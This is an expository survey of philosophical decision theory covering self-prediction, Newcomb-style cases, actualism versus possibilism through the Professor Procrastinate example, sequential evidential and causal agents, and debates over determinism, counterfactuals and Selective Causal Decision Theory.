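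In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the assumption that probabilities are betting rates. He is almost sure that he will fall asleep tonight. But if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, so the bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure. A bet on one's own choice also changes the probability, because it adds a reason to choose the option that wins the bet. This seems right, and it removes the main support for the strong thesis, but it does not show that probabilities for one's own options are useful.

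Hájek also disputes that a person who has such probabilities must regard only the best options as possible. She may doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain she will, she may not yet know which option is rational, and she is deliberating to find out. In the terms of the five-and-ten problem, she has her own code but has not finished running it. A perfect reasoner would know the answer immediately, but Hájek replies that such a reasoner has no need to deliberate. He adds that being certain one will not do something is different from being unable to do it, so a diner who is sure she will order red wine can still order white.

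The strong thesis also implies that the agent cannot give probabilities to some events that she does not choose. Hájek imagines that he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and that he believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gave to her worrying would also be his probability of going to Iraq, so if he cannot give a probability to going, he cannot give one to her worrying. A person whose twin always chooses as she does likewise could not give a probability to the twin's choice.

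Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Suppose the agent thinks that she will take one box with probability 0.99 if the predictor foresaw one box, and with probability 0.01 if the predictor foresaw two. If q is her probability that the predictor foresaw one box, then:

P(one box) = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)

Any value for q gives a probability for her own choice. Levi accepts the strong thesis and infers that the case, described this way, is not a proper decision problem. Hájek counts such consequences against the thesis. Hájek's view is more natural for an agent that must deal with predictors and copies of itself, since it will want to estimate what they have done.

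In some theories, an agent deliberates by revising its probabilities for its own options. Hájek describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which a person starts with a probability for each option and calculates the options' expected utilities. She then raises the probability of every option that has a higher expected utility than her present state of indecision, and repeats the process. By the moment of decision, the option she chooses has a probability of almost 1. If the probabilities of the other options stay above 0 until then, she can keep comparing all the options.

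### What a decision adds to the evidence

Much of the remaining dispute is about what an agent learns from making a decision. Hájek, following the philosopher James Joyce, holds that an agent has better evidence about her choice than onlookers do, because her volition is itself evidence and overrides what anyone could infer from her past behaviour. Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that the parties are often disagreeing about words. They argue that Joyce's rejection of the slogan depends on what he means by "intention", "prediction" and "belief", and that he agrees in substance with those who accept it.

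*Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case in which someone predicts her own action without deciding on it. A student volunteers for a psychology experiment, and neuroscientists implant a chip that controls her thoughts and behaviour. They tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will go walking, but she has not decided to. If she had decided to walk, she would also have had a view of her future, but it would have been based on her reasons for walking rather than on evidence that she will. On this account, someone can know what she will do by deciding to do it, even if she had no way to predict it beforehand.

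Ismael uses a similar distinction to explain why the future seems open to anyone who is part of the world, even if the laws of physics are deterministic. An agent's beliefs guide its movements, so they change some of the facts they are about. Ismael calls this *interference*. It can be positive, as when an influential analyst's favourable forecast raises the price of a stock. It is negative when a prediction makes itself false. In one of her examples, a woman stays up all night over a difficult decision and settles on the cautious option. Her partner remarks, "I knew you'd do that", and she angrily does the opposite.

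An agent usually has to predict her decision to predict her action, because most influences on her action work through her decision. But once she has decided, earlier evidence about what she would decide adds nothing (in statistical terms, the decision *screens off* the evidence). She also cannot be wrong at that moment about what she decides, because sincerely settling on an option is the same as deciding on it.

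Interference makes only the future uncertain, and Ismael explains this by thermodynamics. The universe began in a highly ordered, low-entropy state, so the present is full of records of earlier events, such as footprints and fossils, but has no comparable records of later ones. An agent's present actions leave traces in the future, so its choices can upset only its predictions about the future.

Her argument shows that an agent inside the world has no guarantee of predicting itself correctly, but it doesn't show that the agent will fail. Someone who can overturn a prediction may not want to, and an agent that takes the 10 whatever it hears can safely predict that it will take the 10. Few people behave like the agent D, which fails because it always does the opposite of what is predicted.

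*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the stronger claim that even someone with full information about a free agent and her situation cannot always predict her choice, although she doesn't choose at random. The case of D supports this only if the agent learns of the prediction. An observer with D's code and enough time can predict D every time if they don't tell D the prediction.

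### Outcomes that survive being foreseen

In some games, one can find and remove every outcome that a player would have reason to prevent if it were predicted. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) studies finite games without chance in which players move in turn, see every earlier move, and are never indifferent between two outcomes. The question is which outcome everyone could know in advance without anyone then having reason to prevent it.

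In one of their examples, Peter can stop at once or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate or cheat:

```
Peter --- stops ----------------------> Peter 0,   Mary 0
  |
  +------ trusts --> Mary --- cooperates --> Peter 1,   Mary 1
                      |
                      +------ cheats ------> Peter -1,  Mary 2
```

The standard method is *backward induction*, which starts from the last move. Mary prefers 2 to 1, so she would cheat. Peter foresees this and prefers 0 to −1, so he stops. Both get 0, although both would prefer to get 1 each.

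Fourny and colleagues start from the first move instead.

1. Suppose everyone knows that Peter will trust Mary and she will cheat. Peter would get −1, and he can secure 0 by stopping, so he stops. The prediction has made itself false, and this outcome drops out.
2. Peter now compares the outcomes that are left. Stopping gives him 0 and trusting gives him 1, so he trusts Mary, and the outcome in which he stops drops out too.
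3. Mary has one remaining outcome, in which she cooperates. Each player gets 1.

This argument seems flawed because step 1 relies on Peter stopping, while step 2 concludes that he does not stop. The paper's reply is that step 1 only derives a contradiction from supposing that the outcome in which Mary cheats is known in advance. If it were known, Peter would stop and it would not happen, so it cannot be known. This does not show whether Peter really stops.

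At each move, the player whose turn it is finds his worst remaining outcome. If any remaining outcome follows a different move, he could switch to that move and be sure of doing better, so he would prevent the worst outcome if he foresaw it. He removes that outcome and repeats the step until all the remaining outcomes follow a single move, which he then makes. The next player does the same with the outcomes that are left. The procedure ends because each step removes an outcome and there are only finitely many. Since no player is indifferent between outcomes, there is always exactly one worst outcome to remove, and a single outcome is left at the end. Fourny and colleagues call this outcome the *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* and prove that every game of this kind has exactly one.

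They also prove that no other outcome is better for both players. A player removes an outcome only when it is the worst one left for him, so he prefers any outcome that survives. One of the players removed each outcome other than the final one, and that player is better off with the final one. However, the authors give a case in which one player does worse than under backward induction.

The method also avoids a difficulty in backward induction, which depends on what rational players would do at points in the game that they never reach. In the example, Peter stops because of what Mary would do if he trusted her. But if everyone knows that both are rational, and rational players follow backward induction, he never trusts her, so the hypothesis that he does is inconsistent. The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium requires no assumptions about choices off the path that the players actually follow.

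The result depends on players moving in turn and seeing each other's moves. According to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), a later extension of the theory, a game described as a table of simultaneous choices has at most one such equilibrium and may have none.

The answer also depends on how Mary reasons. Once Peter has trusted her, she is physically able to take 2 instead of 1. Fourny and colleagues assume that she reasons like someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. She thinks that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and stopped, so she would not now be choosing. Someone who takes both boxes would reply that Peter has already moved and that cheating gains Mary 1. Fourny and colleagues consider both ways of thinking rational, but assume that all the players share the first and know that they do. Peter can remove the outcome in which Mary cheats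 only if that assumption is true of her. If she reasons like someone who takes both boxes, he trusts her and gets −1.

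## Should a choice be judged by what the agent could do later or by what it will do?

Peter had to work out what Mary would do before he could decide whether to trust her. Someone who makes several choices over time has the same problem with their own later choices. Most later writers use the case in Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), which adapts an example Holly Goldman published in 1978.

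Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to write a review. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes it. The worst is that he accepts and never writes it, because then nobody does. If he declines, someone less suitable will do the job, which is in between. Nothing would prevent him from writing the review, but he knows that he tends to put such things off. Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 0 and 6, and let p be the probability that he writes the review if he accepts:

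EU(accept) = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p  
EU(decline) = 6

Accepting is better only if p, the probability that he writes the review if he accepts, is above 0.6. If he is certain to put the review off forever, p is 0 and accepting is worth nothing. The hypothesis "I accept and write the review" is physically and logically possible, but in that case it contradicts what he will later choose.

### Actualism and possibilism

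According to *actualism*, an agent should judge an act by what would happen if she did it, including what she would do later. Procrastinate should therefore decline. According to *possibilism*, she should do an act if it belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over her life, so Procrastinate should accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that the two sides can agree that he is able to accept and write. They disagree about whether this ability matters if he will not use it. Both sides usually assume that there is a fact about what he would do, which makes p either 0 or 1.

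Actualists object that a person who follows possibilism can bring about the worst outcome. If Procrastinate accepts because he could write the review, no review appears, and possibilism implies that he should accept even if the missing review would lead to a death. They add that a friend who knows his habits would advise him to decline. Possibilism also seems implausible when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Suppose a woman would benefit from a trip but is so afraid of flying that she would not board the plane. Possibilism implies that she should buy the ticket anyway, which is hard to believe.

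Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has two different kinds of obligation. He ought to accept and write, but given that he would not write, he ought to decline. The friend also ought to do the best she can, which may require her to give false advice. For example, if a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, one should tell him to turn left.

Critics of actualism mainly object that it excuses people for their own vices. Suppose that a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Possibilism can also be too lenient. Suppose that Andy could either play video games tonight and donate to charity tomorrow, or read a book about giving tonight and donate tomorrow. The two plans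 are equally good, but he would donate only if he read the book. Possibilism permits him to play the games because doing so is part of one of the best plans he could carry out.

Jackson and Pargetter defend a form of actualism on which Procrastinate ought to decline and also ought to accept and write, although he cannot do both. They explain that the two verdicts compare different sets of options. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they distinguish evaluating options from selecting the right set of options, which depends on the question being asked. If the question is how to reply to the invitation, declining is best. If the question is what to do over the whole period, accepting and writing is best. The drawback is that he ought to accept and write, but it is false that he ought to accept.

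They also argue that he can still do everything he ought. Their reply, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. He has the power to make that false by accepting and writing it, and then he would have had no duty to decline. But if he declines, he never finds out whether he would have written it. Eve, who took 1 dollar instead of 100, likewise never tested her low estimate of the better option. Procrastinate has a better excuse than Eve, because his estimate rests on his past behavior.

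### Options under present control

On a third view, *securitism*, something is an option only if the agent can now make sure of it. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman call a set of acts *securable* for an agent at a time if she can, at that time, form an intention that would lead her to perform all of them.

Whether Procrastinate should accept then depends on why he would fail to write. If he would put off the review even after sincerely intending to write it, no intention he can form today gets it written, so "accept and write" is not among his present options and he should decline. But suppose he would fail only because he would accept intending to break his promise, and he would both accept and write if he decided today to do so. Then he can secure the best outcome and should. A simple actualist comparison between accepting and declining still favours declining in this case, because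 it takes his present bad intention as given.

Goldman's example of a driver shows why an agent should not take her present choices as given. Jones is in a tunnel behind a slow truck, and she is about to change lanes without accelerating. It would be best to stay in her lane and not accelerate. If she takes it as given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, because that disrupts traffic less. If she takes it as given that she will not accelerate, she should stay in her lane. But if she follows both recommendations, she stays in her lane, accelerates and hits the truck. She can avoid this by comparing complete combinations of present acts.

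Securitism still treats later choices as given if no present intention can change them, so it shares some of actualism's problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, based on one by Jacob Ross, in which kidnappers will corrupt a good woman named Sally. No intention she can form today would ensure that she kills nobody five years from now, but she can ensure that she kills only one person. One version of securitism therefore permits her today to follow a plan that includes the killing. When the time comes, she will be able to refrain, and the same theory will forbid the killing. A securitist can answer that nothing she does today would secure the better result. That is accurate, but the theory still permits her to adopt a plan that she should later abandon.

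### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent facing a series of decisions can plan in three ways. A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and ignores whether it will want to carry the plan out. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its own later choices by backward induction and picks the best first step given those predictions. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan and keeps to it, even if it later prefers something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book.

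To see the difference, let Procrastinate have one more option. He can accept and also make a bet with a colleague that he will write the review. Arranging the bet costs him 1, and he loses another 4 if he does not write. Assume too that his preferences will change. When the review is due, the effort will matter more to him than it does today, so he will value writing at 2 and not writing at 5, before any costs of the bet:

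```

value     value when

today     review is due
declines ----------------------------------->    6           -

accepts --------> writes ------------------->   10           2
          \-----> does not write ----------->    0           5

accepts, bets --> writes ------------------->    9           1
          \-----> does not write ----------->   -5           0
```

The naive chooser accepts without a bet because "accept and write" is worth 10 to him today, more than any other option. When the review is due, not writing it is worth 5 to him and writing it is worth 2, so he does not write it. That outcome is worth 0 by the values he started with.

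The sophisticated chooser first predicts what he would do later. If he accepted without a bet, he would not write, so accepting would be worth 0. If he accepted and made the bet, he would write, because he would then prefer 1 to 0, so accepting with the bet is worth 9. Declining is worth 6, so he accepts and makes the bet. If no bet were available, he would decline.

The resolute chooser accepts without a bet and writes the review, although not writing would suit him better when the time comes. He gets 10. The sophisticated chooser pays 1 for an incentive that the resolute chooser does not need.

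This argument gives strong reason to be resolute but little reason to assume that one is. Someone who chooses "accept and write" but lacks the resolve to write gets 0, as the naive chooser does. Under possibilism, Procrastinate should accept whether or not he will write, whereas a resolute chooser accepts because he will write. The hypothesis that he accepts and writes is true of the resolute chooser but not the naive one. Similarly, a truthful promise to pay the driver would save the traveller in the desert if she were resolute enough to keep it.

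Keeping to a plan is also unwise if the agent has since learned something important. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn calls a decision situation naive when an agent chooses a whole course of action by its present expected utility. This would be rational if the agent had to decide everything at once, but usually it will choose again later, perhaps with better information. The standard theory uses backward induction to allow for new information. Spohn argues that a plan should also allow for forgetting, addiction, education and changes of taste, which alter the agent's beliefs or desires in other ways.

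Spohn proposes that the agent first judge which of its possible future points of view would be superior to its present one, which inferior, and which neither. Learning leads to a superior point of view, while forgetting or brainwashing leads to an inferior one. Roughly, the agent should seek superior points of view and guard against inferior ones, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens sang. So Procrastinate has reason to bind himself if his later reluctance is just laziness, but if he learns in the meantime that the review would harm someone, the bet only gives him an incentive to make a mistake. The proposal depends on a prior judgement about which point of view is better, and much of the disagreement about resolute choice is about that judgement.

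### Evasion and proper planning

A sophisticated chooser treats some of its own later decisions as facts to plan around, which can look like evading responsibility. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only making a prediction. He seems to be speculating about his own conduct when he ought to be deciding what to do.

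The philosopher Berislav Marušić calls this "epistemic evasion". On his view, someone who uses evidence to settle what she will do, when that is up to her, treats it as if it were not. White disagrees. A woman may predict that if she telephones her mother on Mother's Day, she will say something cruel, and so send an email instead. She thinks she cannot settle the matter *now*, because she may break any resolution to be kind once the call begins. But she can still accept that the cruel words would be her own choice and fault. Levi's argument against predicting one's present choice does not apply either, because she is predicting a later choice.

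White considers a rule on which Procrastinate should choose the option with the highest expected value, given the probabilities of her later acts. The threshold of 0.6 comes from this rule. Under the rule, a person should sometimes try even when failure is likely. For example, a criminal outside a police station may doubt that he will go through with a confession, but confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway.

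But White thinks the rule permits too much. Pierre has learned a friend's secret and knows he is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that since he will betray her sooner or later, he may as well do it today, when the story will impress the people he is with. If his prediction is right, telling the secret today may well have the higher expected value, but it is still a betrayal, and his prediction doesn't excuse it.

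White's answer is an *anti-opportunism constraint*. It applies when an agent expects to fail if she attempts the ideal course, and a failed attempt would be worse than a second-best course. Some reasons for preferring the second-best course to a failed attempt are also reasons for preferring it to the ideal. An agent who could rely on herself would have to set these reasons aside, because the case for the ideal outweighs them. White holds that an agent who expects to fail must set them aside too, and justify the second-best course by the remaining reasons alone. The woman who sends an email satisfies the constraint because she wants to spare her mother's feelings, an aim that a kind telephone call would also serve. Pierre violates it because he wants to impress people, which conflicts with keeping the secret.

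The constraint can change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose that only 4 of the 6 points for declining come from a substitute reviewer doing the job, and the other 2 come from a free weekend, which he would spend writing or worrying if he accepted. The free weekend is a reason to prefer declining even to accepting and writing, so its 2 points don't count. One natural way to apply the constraint is then to compare 10p with 4, so he should accept if p is above 0.4.

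White is less sure about acts that help a person to succeed. Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full packet, because she will probably start again and cigarettes are expensive. Saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, so the constraint permits it. Perhaps she should ignore the cost of a wasted packet, since throwing it away would help her quit. But White grants that the large benefit of even slightly better odds of quitting may be enough to explain why she should throw it away.

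In *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi considers cases in which a person predicts that she will do the right thing. A witness may be certain that she will tell the truth in court, and her certainty may be part of her reason for agreeing to testify. Hieronymi argues that if people can rely on predictions of firmness when making a decision, relying on predictions of weakness cannot be wrong merely because they are predictions. She also distinguishes certainty about an outcome from lack of control over it. A person with a 30% chance of developing a genetic disease may be unable to affect that chance, so she should plan around it even though the outcome is uncertain. The witness is certain of her testimony because it depends on a decision she expects to make.

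Procrastinate has reasons to write, but his evidence about himself suggests that he won't. Hieronymi thinks he should usually look for a way to make himself write, such as a side bet. If he can't find one, she thinks he should decline, and that merely resolving more firmly to write would be irresponsible. Either way, he can't count on his later self, which she regards as a defect of agency, though an ordinary one.

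She calls only two kinds of pretence bad faith, both taken from Jean-Paul Sartre. In the first, a person pretends that a prediction settles what he will do, so he has no decision left to make. In the second, Sartre's gambler treats a past decision as if it settled the future without any further effort from him. A naive chooser who assumes he will follow today's plan without further effort resembles the gambler. Hieronymi largely agrees with White about Pierre, but she faults Pierre's present reasons rather than his attitude to his weakness. He is acting now on a wish to impress people, which he would consider a poor reason for betraying his friend later.

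### Evidential decisions over time

The same issue arises in the mathematics of EDT. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) consider an agent that alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state of the world, such as an illness, may influence both what the agent does and what it observes. The agent's probability model μ also covers its own actions, as does joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts actions and observations together. The model must give every action positive probability to avoid dividing by zero.

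An evidential agent can treat only its next action as evidence, or its whole policy. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the observation that follows, u(e) its utility, and π the policy. The two values are:

V_action(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V_action(next)]  
V_policy(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a, later actions follow π) × [u(e) + V_policy(next)]

Each sum runs over the possible observations e. "Next" stands for the history extended by a and e, together with the action that π prescribes there. After the last step the value is 0, so one can compute everything backwards from the end. For CDT, the formula is:

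V_causal(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V_causal(next)]

The term do(a) stands for CDT's intervention on the action. One could also intervene on all the later actions, but Everitt and colleagues prove that this makes no difference, so CDT has only one natural extension. Intervening on an action cuts it off from its causes, so the action is no evidence about the hidden state, and it cannot affect earlier observations.

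All three theories also require the policy to be *time consistent*, meaning that at every point it must prescribe the action with the highest value there. This makes the agents sophisticated choosers. The requirement matters in a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the policy formula gives 990,000 both to the plan "look, then take one box whatever is there" and to taking one box without looking. But an agent that has looked would gain 1,000 by taking both boxes, so it would abandon the first plan. Both kinds of evidential agent therefore refuse to look, even though looking is free. The action formula already valued the first plan at only 500,000, because the decision to look is no evidence about the contents.

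The two evidential agents make different choices in an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. It can pay a doctor 4 to remove any infection. If it does not, an infection lowers its utility by 10. An agent that skips the doctor meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. Petting the kitten is worth 1. In the model, infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with 0.2. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, since petting it would be evidence of infection. If an agent meets the kitten and does not pet it, the probability of infection is 1/21, so its expected utility from then on is −10/21.

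The agents differ over whether to see the doctor. For the action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor is no evidence either way. It expects to be infected and meet no kitten with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 2/5:

V_action(skip) = 2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) = −30/7 ≈ −4.3

This is worse than −4, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on its plan not to pet a kitten, and the probability of meeting no kitten falls to 10/31:

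V_policy(skip) = 10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31 ≈ −3.5

This is better than −4, so it skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that even before it meets a kitten, it treats its unwillingness to pet one as a sign of health. The CDT agent sees the doctor, although it would pet a kitten if it met one.

The explanation is intuitive, but the figure of 10/31 depends on a detail of the model. The agent takes a second action even if no kitten appears. That action changes nothing, but the policy specifies it and the model gives it probability 1/2, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of the case with no kitten. If the agent took no second action in that case, the same method would give about −5.1 for skipping the doctor, and both evidential agents would go to the doctor. This happens because conditioning on a policy only rules out histories in which the agent breaks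 it. An agent that meets no kitten cannot break the rule "if there is a kitten, do not pet it", just as a material conditional is true whenever its first half is false. The formula therefore doesn't fully capture what the agent *would* do with a kitten it never meets.

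## What if choosing otherwise would have required different laws or a different past?

As philosophers usually describe the case, Procrastinate could write the review without breaking any law of physics. But if the laws are deterministic and he will not write it, a world in which he writes it must either break those laws or differ from ours at every earlier time.

This is awkward for CDT, which compares an agent's options while holding fixed whatever she cannot affect. In the blog post *Decision-making under determinism*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that the agent has no causal control over the past or the laws. Yet if CDT holds both fixed, only one choice remains. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, states the dilemma as two claims about someone who might have chosen differently. If she had, no law of nature would have been violated, and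 the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Both claims seem true, but if the laws are deterministic, standard theories must deny one of them.

### Small miracles and different pasts

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. On David Lewis's account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the possible worlds where A happens that are most similar to the actual world. Lewis took these worlds to match the actual world until shortly before A, when a small "miracle", a violation of the actual laws, brings A about. Afterwards, everything follows the actual laws again.

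The philosopher Arif Ahmed illustrates this in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of an article he published in 2014. Suppose that Richard Nixon does not press the button on his washing machine. In the closest worlds where he does press it, history is the same until a neuron fires in his brain that did not actually fire. He then presses the button, and his clothes are ready an hour later. The neuron's firing is a miracle in the sense that it violates the laws of the actual world. It does not violate the laws of the world in which it happens, since a world's laws are by definition true in it.

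Cian Dorr defended the opposite answer in a 2016 article, arguing that the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different. Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) illustrates an odd consequence of this view with a cup. It sounds wrong to say that if someone had dropped the cup, the initial stages of the Big Bang would have been different, but it also sounds wrong to say that the laws of physics would have been different.

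The disagreement hardly matters for ordinary decisions, because Nixon's clothes depend on the button under both accounts. But Ahmed devised two cases in which the payoffs depend on the distant past or on the laws.

### Betting on the past

Billie has written a proposition, P, on a slip of paper, and he offers Suzie a choice of two bets. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. Her gains and losses in dollars are:

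| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | 1 | −10 |

Billie then tells her that P is the following proposition: the state of the world at a time in the distant past, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. (Ahmed picks Christmas Day, 10 million BC.) Suzie believes that the laws are deterministic and that she is free, at least in the sense that decision theory should be able to advise her.

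Let q be her probability that P is true. She cannot affect the distant past, and in Lewis's closest worlds it is the same whichever way she moves her hand. CDT therefore uses the same q for both bets:

U(Bet 1) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1  
U(Bet 2) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 comes out 9 dollars better whatever q is. But if Suzie raises her hand, the past and the laws did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses 1 dollar. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins 1 dollar. EDT therefore assigns −1 to raising her hand and 1 to lowering it. Bet 1 looks better because of the 10 and the −10 in the table, which describe outcomes that cannot happen. Ahmed concludes that CDT gives plainly wrong advice and is false.

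The argument relies on the premise that the distant past would have been the same whichever bet Suzie took, which Dorr denies. On his account, if she had raised her hand, a different past would have led to her raising it, and P would have been false. A version of CDT that uses his counterfactuals therefore recommends Bet 2.

The exact wording of P also matters. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a later post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz points out that if P is merely the claim that the past *causes* Suzie to lower her hand, she can make P false by raising it, and CDT also recommends Bet 2. Ahmed avoids this by wording P in terms of the laws of the actual world. P then stays true in a world where the past is the same but a miracle makes her raise her hand. Another difficulty is that if Billie settles the bet by watching Suzie's hand, Suzie's winnings depend on her hand and not on the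 past, so CDT again recommends Bet 2.

Schwarz's preferred version has no bookmaker. The agent strongly prefers that the past be one that, given the laws, leads to her lowering her hand, but she also enjoys raising it. He thinks this resembles Newcomb's problem, with the past in place of the prediction, and he leans towards raising the hand because she at least enjoys that. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may well agree, so the case is less damaging to CDT than the version with Billie, where the sure loss is obvious and hard to defend.

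### Betting on the laws

Schwarz thinks Ahmed's other case is the real challenge. In it, Suzie is 99% sure of a deterministic theory, L, and someone asks her whether it is true. She can raise her hand to affirm L or lower it to deny L. She gets 1 if she answers truly and 0 otherwise, and her answer has no influence on the laws. Obviously she should affirm L.

To apply CDT, sort the possible pasts by what they imply when combined with L. Some imply that she lowers her hand, and others that she raises it:

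| | Past and L imply she lowers it | Past and L imply she raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Raises hand, affirms L | L must be false, so she gets 0 | She gets 1 if L is true |
| Lowers hand, denies L | She gets 1 if L is false | L must be false, so she gets 1 |

Denying L is at least as good in both columns. It is strictly better if there is any chance that L is false in the first column when she lowers her hand, or in the second when she raises it. Since she cannot affect which column she is in, this reasoning implies that she should deny a theory she is almost sure is true.

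Williamson and Sandgren set out Ahmed's argument in terms of Lewis's counterfactuals. If L is true and the agent affirms it, denying it would have taken a miracle, which would have made L false and her denial correct. If L is true and she denies it, affirming it would also have taken a miracle, so her affirmation would have been wrong. So whenever she would win by affirming L, she would also win by denying it. For example, if she is sure that she will affirm L, affirming it is worth 0.99 to her and denying it is worth at least 0.99.

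This case depends on the premise that if L is true, L would have been false had she answered differently. Determinism implies this premise if the past would have been the same and we consider only possible worlds. Dorr rejects the premise because he holds that the laws would have been the same, so his version of CDT recommends affirming L.

Schwarz prefers Dorr's theory to EDT but has a reservation about its verdict in the restated bet on the past. Under the theory, the agent should lower her hand because the past she wants would then have been in place. But that past would not have been in place *because* she lowered her hand. By lowering it, she would give up something she enjoys and bring about nothing good.

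### Elga's proof

A causal decision theorist might hope for a better theory of counterfactuals that recommends affirming L and still taking both boxes. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a very general class, which he calls *suppositional*, can recommend both. A suppositional decision theory values each option by averaging the values of possible worlds, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she takes that option. EDT and the best-known versions of CDT are all suppositional, but they differ in how the supposition changes the probabilities.

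In Elga's first case, an agent bets on a deterministic theory D that she thinks is more likely true than false. She should affirm D by raising her hand. In his other case, "Newcomb on the past", she gets a million if D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together imply that she raises her hand. She also gets a thousand if she does not raise it. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, and not raising her hand corresponds to taking both boxes.

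Write P_raise and P_lower for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises or lowers her hand. The proof then comes down to four lines:

1. If she raises her hand and D is true, H is true as well. So P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H).
2. Lowering her hand is better for every positive M and T only if P_raise(H) ≤ P_lower(H). Otherwise, a large enough M would outweigh T.
3. If she lowers her hand and H is true, D is false. So P_lower(H) ≤ P_lower(not D).
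4. Therefore P_raise(D) ≤ P_lower(not D).

In the bet on the laws, P_raise(D) is the value of affirming D and P_lower(not D) is the value of denying it. So under a suppositional theory that always recommends taking both boxes, affirming a deterministic theory can never be better than denying it.

The same lines show why an agent cannot hold fixed everything she cannot affect. In discussing Elga's challenge, Fusco states the constraint that if an agent is certain that a proposition is causally independent of her options, supposing one of those options should not change the proposition's probability. Applying this constraint to both H and D turns line 4 into P(D) ≤ 1 − P(D), which is false for any agent who is more than 50% sure of D.

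Elga describes several responses without choosing among them. One can deny that the agent must affirm D, perhaps on the grounds that laws only summarize what happens, so her choice influences them. One can deny that she must always take both boxes, as Dorr does and as EDT implies, or one can give up suppositional theories. Elga suggests that a theory might hold the laws fixed in one decision and the past in another, but nobody has a general rule for when to do which, and some decisions could combine both bets.

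### Leaving out outcomes that break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept that if Suzie took Bet 1 while P was true, she would win 10 dollars. They deny that this gives her any reason to take the bet, because she knows she could win that way only if the laws were violated, and counting on that would be wishful thinking.

Their theory, *Selective Causal Decision Theory*, starts from what Lewis called dependency hypotheses. Each one, K, specifies what outcome every option would bring about. Before evaluating an option A, the agent sets aside the hypotheses under which taking A would break the laws. Let D_A say that one of these is true. She then spreads her probability over the others by conditioning, and takes the average as usual:

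U_R(A) = Σ C(K | not D_A) × u(A, K)

Here C is her probability function and u(A, K) is the utility of the outcome of A under K. If P is true, the laws rule out Bet 1, and if P is false, they rule out Bet 2. With Ahmed's payoffs, that leaves:

U_R(Bet 1) = C(not P | not P) × (−1) = −1  
U_R(Bet 2) = C(P | P) × 1 = 1

So Suzie takes Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent does not know of any outcome that would break the laws, so she excludes no outcomes and takes both boxes, as she would under CDT. Belief in determinism doesn't change this unless she also knows *which* outcomes the laws exclude.

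Another of their examples makes the exclusion look sensible. Simone can bet on a claim about the past that she thinks is 99% likely. She wins a car worth 10,000 dollars if the claim is true and loses 10 dollars if it is false. But she knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she does not bet. At her present probabilities, the bet is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.90 dollars under CDT. Under Selective CDT it is worth −10 dollars, which is what she would get if she bet.

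The theory does not give every option a value. If Suzie is certain that P is true, then C(not P | not P) has the form 0/0, which is undefined. EDT has the same problem when an agent is certain of her own action. Sandgren and Williamson's rule forbids any option with no outcome worth taking seriously. This covers options the agent has excluded entirely, but not options whose remaining outcomes have probability 0.

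The theory also gave the same values as EDT in Suzie's case. This happens whenever every hypothesis settles what the agent does, because the hypotheses left for an option are then exactly those in which she takes it. Sandgren and Williamson reply that they exclude an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile given the laws, not because the option is evidence against it.

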